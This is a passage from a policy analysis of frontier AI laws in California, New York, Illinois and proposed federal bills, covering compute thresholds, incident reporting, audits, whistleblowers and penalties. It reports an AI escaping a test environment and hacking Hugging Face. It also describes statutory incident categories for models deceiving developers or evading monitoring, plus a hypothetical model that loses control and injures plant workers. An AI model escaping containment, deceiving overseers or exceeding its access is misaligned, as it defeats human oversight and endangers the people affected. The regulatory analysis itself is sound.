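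The committee wasn't confident in the 10^26 FLOP figure either. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day cause critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. It therefore let a new state body change the compute thresholds starting in 2027.

The committee had more serious doubts about fine-tuning. Under the amended bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 FLOP became responsible for the result, while the original developer remained responsible for smaller changes. But OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures that the committee considered plausible, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

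### The final version and the veto

| | 8 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | As passed in August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or expected to match a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | The same as in June, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 x 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million |
| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
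| If the risk is unreasonable | Developer must "refrain" from release | Developer must "refrain" from release | Release is illegal |

The committee had worried that "refrain" might only require developers to try not to release a dangerous model, so the requirement in the last row became stricter, even though the capability tests were removed.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could use the model only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. This worked as a capability limit on release, although good safeguards could make the risk acceptable. The bill also required an independent audit every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach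 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, includes Newsom's veto message on SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

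The objection about small models has since become stronger. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. This is good evidence that models outside a law like SB 1047 can be dangerous. It doesn't show that they are as dangerous as the largest models, and it is a reason to cover more models, not to leave the largest ones unregulated.

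The April draft would have only partly met Newsom's objection. Its benchmark comparison would have covered smaller models that perform well on general benchmarks. But a specialized model for designing viruses, trained with 10^24 FLOP, would probably do badly on those benchmarks and escape the law. To cover such a model, a legislature would need to require tests for the dangerous ability itself in models of every size.

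### Whom SB 53 covers

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 largely follows this approach. It lets developers decide how to manage the risks and does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, but it requires developers to publish what they do and report certain information to the state.

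SB 53 also keeps the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this may require another law.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 x 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 x 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 x 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

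SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to do so. A company is therefore covered from the first day of a training run that it plans to take past that threshold.

The definition is less clear when two companies contribute to a model's training. Suppose the first company trains an open-weight model with 7 x 10^25 FLOP and the second adds 4 x 10^25. The result seems to be a frontier model, but neither company alone has used more than 10^26 FLOP, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer. SB 1047 would not have covered this model either, since its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already above the threshold. In the EU, the second company would normally become a provider, because it used more than a third of the original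 compute.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with no sales therefore counts as large if a big technology company controls it. An independent start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sold only $40 million of services does not, because investment does not count as revenue. If the start-up's revenue rises to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

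The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes these thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. The revenue test does this only for some of the duties:

| Duty or rule | All frontier developers | Only large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic transparency report for each release | Yes | |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | |
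| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| No retaliation against protected whistleblowers | Yes | |
| Published safety framework | | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments | | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for concerns | | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | | Yes |

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large frontier developers. The state might be able to use other laws against a smaller developer that fails to report.

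### Deaths, damage and the three routes

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
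- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

According to the 2025 committee analysis, the list follows the California Report's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. In the committee's view, each of the three items on the list would previously have required an expert. An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but a late amendment folded that definition into the definition of the risk. The law therefore still uses capability to define the risk, but not to determine which companies it covers.

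SB 53's definition is narrower than SB 1047's "critical harm". SB 1047 had a lower damage threshold of $500 million and included other grave harms of similar severity. The difference in how the bills treat cyberattacks may matter most. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital network, directs every step itself, and 60 patients die. SB 1047 included attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions. SB 53 probably excludes this attack because the criminals supervised the model. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have to assess the risk of such an attack, and also the risk of harmful manipulation, which is missing from California's list.

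SB 53 also excludes several kinds of harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and lawful activity of the federal government is excluded. The bill also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion for a weapon recipe that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot, which fixes one of the problems the committee had found in SB 1047.

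SB 53's definition is less exact than the figures of 50 people and $1 billion make it look. The figures are easy to apply after a disaster, but a developer has to apply them in advance, and SB 53 does not specify how likely the disaster must be. Companies might therefore disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths is a material risk.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

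Every large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a safety framework for catastrophic risks that describes its approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside testing and internal use of its models. The second of the ten is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

This is the only place where SB 53 mentions capability thresholds, and it leaves their content to the developer. A framework may but need not have several tiers. The EU's Code is more demanding, since it requires measurable tiers for four specified risks.

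Still, SB 53 gives the companies' thresholds legal force. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, and the state can penalize it if it does not. Suppose a company promises in its framework to get outside testing for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. If its model solves 70 and the company releases it without that testing, the company has broken the law. A company that had made no such promise would not break the law by releasing the same model without outside testing.

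This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. "We will consider outside testing" is much harder to violate than a promise tied to a score. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent. It must publish a material change with a justification within 30 days, but the wording seems to allow it to raise a threshold, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. Public criticism is the main restraint. The ban on materially false statements about compliance also helps, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

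### Reports on releases and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Little of this concerns safety, but large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

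The committee justifies these reports by analogy with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Under SB 53, a model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report. Large frontier developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential. The California Report had argued for oversight of internal use because a sufficiently capable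 model might deceive its developer and get around safety controls before anyone outside the company had seen it.

### Incident reports

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

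- unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

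The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If someone steals a frontier model but has not yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft, although a warning would be most useful then. The committee lists the harm requirement among the late changes made in response to the bill's opponents, who included business groups such as the Chamber of Progress. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

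The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who report that a frontier developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

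SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. One amendment removed contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected along with unpaid advisers.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside the safety team who report a violation of SB 53, but it leaves a gap for dangers that break no law. An engineer on another team who learns that a model can help build a weapon may have no protection for reporting it if the company has followed its framework.

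Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company at least $15 million. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the penalty, unless the state could prove many separate violations.

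### Who can change the definitions

SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The first versions of SB 53 gave similar power to the Attorney General, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The enacted version gives no agency this power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, and the legislature decides. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

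The department could recommend a capability criterion. The committee expected training to become more efficient and thought compute might stop being the best indicator of catastrophic risk, so it wanted the department to be free to look beyond compute and revenue. But SB 53 also tells the department to consider whether companies can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result, all of which favour compute.

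Leaving the decision to elected legislators makes it more legitimate, but also slower. If the department recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopted it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028, and several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

### The first year

The incident rules faced their first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This follows fairly directly from the definitions, since nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident comes closest, but it requires the model to deceive its developer, and exploiting a software flaw to get out of a test environment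 is not obviously deception.

SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape, since its list of incidents included critical failures of technical controls and models acting on their own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have disputed that the escape increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had then asked for a stricter law. The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

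The new definition would matter more than the extension to training. SB 53's incident rules already apply to frontier models that nobody outside the company can use, and the Hugging Face hack fell outside those rules because it did not cause the required harm. OpenAI's definition would remove the harm requirement, but it would not cover a model that sabotaged only its own developer's systems.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, draws broader lessons from the year, noting that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that gives lawmakers evidence for later rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build the state's capacity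 to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some basic questions as unsettled, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

The report is well informed but not detached. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group whose recommendations SB 53 implemented, and now works at Anthropic. Another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which administers much of the law. AEI is a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

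The year's events support the "trust" half of the approach better than the "verify" half. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim, but SB 53 gives them few means to do so. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries that the developers write. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no power under the law to test a model, and a late amendment removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports.

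It is too early to judge how much the state has learned from the confidential reports. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will publish their first anonymized summaries in 2027, and AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026, would build on SB 53, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

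## The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models that largely copies California's SB 53, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter and also covered models distilled from larger ones, but the state rewrote it in 2026. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a yearly independent audit, which neither California's law nor New York's requires.

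### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, around 19 March, so it was apparently in force for about a week before the amended version replaced it.

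| | New York, passed in 2025 | New York, amended in 2026 | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Covered if training the smaller model cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
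| Named harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Who receives them | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
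| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

### Distilled models

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million.

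For example, a developer might distil a frontier model into a student with 40 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 4.8 x 10^24 FLOP and costs about $7 million on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, at $2 an hour each. The 2025 text would have covered the student if it was about as capable as the original. Under the amended law, the student is not a frontier model because its training used about a twentieth of the compute threshold.

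The distillation rule also had gaps. It did not specify how similar a distilled model had to be to the original, so it was unclear whether the rule would have covered one that matched the original at hacking but was much worse at everything else. More importantly, all the duties in the 2025 text fell on large developers, meaning those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that distilled a competitor's model for $7 million would have had no duties until it had trained about 15 such models. The rule would mainly have covered smaller versions that large developers make of their own models.

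Those versions are no longer covered if the developer trains them from scratch, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on them or report incidents that involve only them. But when a developer modifies an existing model, the compute total still includes the original training run. A model made by pruning, which removes parameters from a larger model, is therefore probably still a frontier model if the larger one was.

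### What New York gave up and what it kept

The most important provision New York dropped from the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, is the ban on dangerous releases. The 2025 text prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and "deploy" included many uses inside the company. Developers also no longer have to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the Attorney General has lost the right to see their safety protocols almost unredacted. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had audits and whistleblower protections. Both were gone before the legislature passed the bill.

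The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but applies it to far fewer of them. The 2025 text required a report when an incident, such as theft of the model or failure of a safety control, gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm.

Some of the amendments broadened the law. The casualty threshold fell, and the list of dangerous conduct now includes evading the developer's control. The $100 million cost test is gone, so a fall in chip prices can no longer exempt a model. Smaller frontier developers, who had no duties under the 2025 text, must now publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

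The revenue test, by contrast, narrows the group of developers with additional obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up with only $40 million in revenue that has spent $150 million on training a frontier model would have had every duty in the 2025 text and now has only the basic ones.

New York remains stricter than California in several ways. It gives developers less time to report most incidents than the 15 days California allows, a difference that CCIA, a technology trade association, noted when comparing New York's 2025 text with California's SB 53. New York can also impose higher penalties for repeated violations. California lets large developers choose a reasonable schedule for reporting on risks from internal use, while New York's new office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

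Large frontier developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the office's costs. They have to name their main owners and three contacts, and renew the registration every two years. The law gives the office no power to judge whether a model is safe enough, so registration is not a licence. A developer that fails to register owes $1,000 a day in addition to any other penalty. A full year of this penalty is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register.

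The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

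The office can make rules to implement the law and add reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their safety frameworks or more information after an incident. Spangler reports that Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". This would probably take a new statute, because the existing one requires no particular safeguard. The office probably cannot change the 10^26 threshold by rule either, but it can recommend changes in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

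### Illinois and the independent audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses essentially the same definitions as the amended New York law. Like that law, it requires large frontier developers to register, but they must do so every year. The duties to publish a safety framework and to undergo audits begin in 2028. The delay for frameworks matters little, because the same companies already have to publish them in California.

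Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the most significant difference between the three states' laws. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor who has experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

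The audit gives the public some evidence, beyond the developer's own word, that the developer keeps its promises. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, which lets the developer decide what to promise. Suppose a company's framework requires stronger security only once a model solves 95 of 100 hacking tasks. The auditor can find that the company tested its model properly and followed the rule, but has no legal standard for judging whether 95 is too high. The state also has a right only to the redacted report, so the auditor may know more about the company's safety than the officials who enforce the law.

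Illinois protects whistleblowers in safety roles, as California does, while New York's law has no such provision. California does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who learns of a danger that breaks no law. Illinois gives that engineer some protection, at least for warnings inside the company, because its general Whistleblower Act covers employees who tell a supervisor or board member about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

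Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal law in place of the Illinois Act, but only if the federal law requires equivalent audits. New York would accept a federal substitute only for its rules on incident reports.

### One incident in both states

Suppose a large developer sells a frontier model to customers in New York and Illinois. In 2027, the developer loses control of the model while it is running as an agent. The model interferes with machinery at a chemical plant, and two workers suffer burns. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March, the developer's engineers find logs that make the cause reasonably clear. All three states define this as a critical safety incident because loss of control has caused bodily injury.

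| Law | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| California, for comparison | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, 16 March |

If the model still controls the machinery and could kill someone, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the local police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. This 24-hour rule applies in all three states.

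A smaller frontier developer would have the same deadlines, though the penalties for missing them apply only to large ones.

New York's 72-hour deadline is slightly uncertain because it runs either from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer could argue that it may wait for its own determination, which might take weeks. The Illinois law uses only the reasonable-belief standard, so this argument would be of little help to a company covered by both laws.

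New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it might not cover an unreleased model that a company builds and tests only in California. Illinois's reporting rule has no such limit, but the state could have trouble enforcing it for an incident with no connection to Illinois.

If the model had broken into the plant's computers without hurting anyone, neither state would probably have required the developer to report it, just as California's law did not require a report of the Hugging Face hack. New York's 2025 text probably would have, because it covered failures of safety controls and models acting on their own without a user's request.

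### The role of capability

Both laws cover models based on compute and assign the main duties to developers based on revenue. Neither uses capability to determine scope, although the 2025 RAISE Act covered a distilled model only if its capabilities were similar to its parent's.

Both laws use capability to trigger duties, but each large developer sets the level in its own framework, as in California. Neither law contains a capability limit. In an October 2026 report for AEI, John Bailey describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and approves of holding developers to their safety commitments. New York and Illinois do this by penalizing large developers that break their own frameworks.

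### Uniform laws and an ageing threshold

Shared definitions make compliance cheaper, because a developer can determine once whether the laws cover it and write one framework for all three states. According to Capitol News Illinois (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40 percent of the US AI market, which gives their laws the effect of a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also calls them "essentially a national framework", while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The texts of the laws mostly support Crowell & Moring's view, because a company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule wherever they differ, as they do on deadlines, registration and audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks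 and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Uniform definitions also help the states work together. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's office may already pass incident reports to other government bodies. Because all three states define an incident the same way, their reports would be easy to compare but would all miss the same incidents.

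The main objection to copying SB 53 concerns its compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A definition meant for a handful of models would cover hundreds. Meanwhile, developers are learning to train equally capable models with less compute, which *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) also gives as a reason such definitions may not last. Reasoning models add to the problem because they do much of their computation after training, when they answer questions. Two models with the same capabilities could therefore fall under different rules. The center wants a federal body to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

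Covering 200 models would be less of a burden than it sounds, because a large developer needs only one framework for all its frontier models, and a smaller developer's transparency reports contain little more than basic facts. Failing to cover dangerous models is the more serious problem, and New York made it worse by deleting its rule on distilled models. The state could restore the rule just for developers the law already covers, so that the law would apply to more models but no additional companies.

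The copied definitions will also match only until one state changes its own. No agency in the three states can change the threshold by itself. California's first recommendations on its definitions are due by January 2027, while New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If California adopted a new threshold in 2027, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until their legislatures acted.

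## United States federal proposals and executive action

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, though several bills and drafts proposed public criteria. The executive branch had already delayed or withdrawn models under criteria that were mostly secret.

The compute threshold in the state laws comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

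### Four proposals for a federal law

| Proposal | Models and companies covered | Harm | Power over models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft of 4 June 2026 | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | No power to stop a model merely because it is dangerous |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June | Models chosen by the Commerce Department | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Reporting only |
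| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers that earn and spend more | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported on 16 October | In the proposals behind it, developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also have high AI revenue or spending | The same figures, but fewer causes | A judge can block a model if the risk is imminent |

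The bills of 25 June and 23 July are separate. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) attributes the June bill to Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, and the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The department would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. A developer might have to report a dangerous capability even if it had not caused an incident.

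Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with his main co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill developed out of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

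### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does. The text of 22 July prints the threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors mean 10^26.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Further duties depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates:

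- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports on its risk management at least every six months.

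This differs from the revenue test in the state laws. A start-up that has earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would count as large under the bill but not in California. The reverse is true of a software company that earns $2 billion a year but has spent $400 million on AI in three years.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk follows the one in California's SB 53 but adds help in making cyber weapons. Its definition of an incident is much broader than SB 53's, because it counts theft of a model's parameters and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours.

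As in the state laws, each large developer would choose its own capability thresholds. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, including how developers identify these thresholds. For example, the Under Secretary could probably require every framework to include a measurable threshold for hacking.

The verification organizations would also have a legal standard to apply, which auditors in Illinois lack. They would have to judge whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, though a less useful model with the same risk might fail.

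This standard is better than none, but both figures would be little more than guesses, and the bill does not specify whose benefits count. The bill also does not expressly require a developer to follow the organization's recommendations. The developer must explain its response, and the Under Secretary receives the organization's opinion on whether that response is adequate.

### A threshold that can only rise

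The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold by regulation but not lower it. Raising it would make sense if hundreds of harmless models exceeded it. But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, accounting for gains in training efficiency. If a model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP could plan an attack on a power grid, only Congress could bring it under the law.

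According to Biometric Update, an earlier bill, from 2025, would instead have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress approved it.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

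### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As under SB 1047, a capable model could be acceptable if it had good safeguards.

The word "imminent" restricts this power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the disaster would happen years from now, so the Secretary could argue that almost any catastrophic risk qualifies.

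The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. If a developer receives one on 1 March, the order takes effect immediately and the developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. Violating either order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

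Courts could not review the provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore take a model off the market for six weeks and then let the order lapse without a court deciding whether it was lawful. The bill limits repeated use of this tactic by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order against the same conduct.

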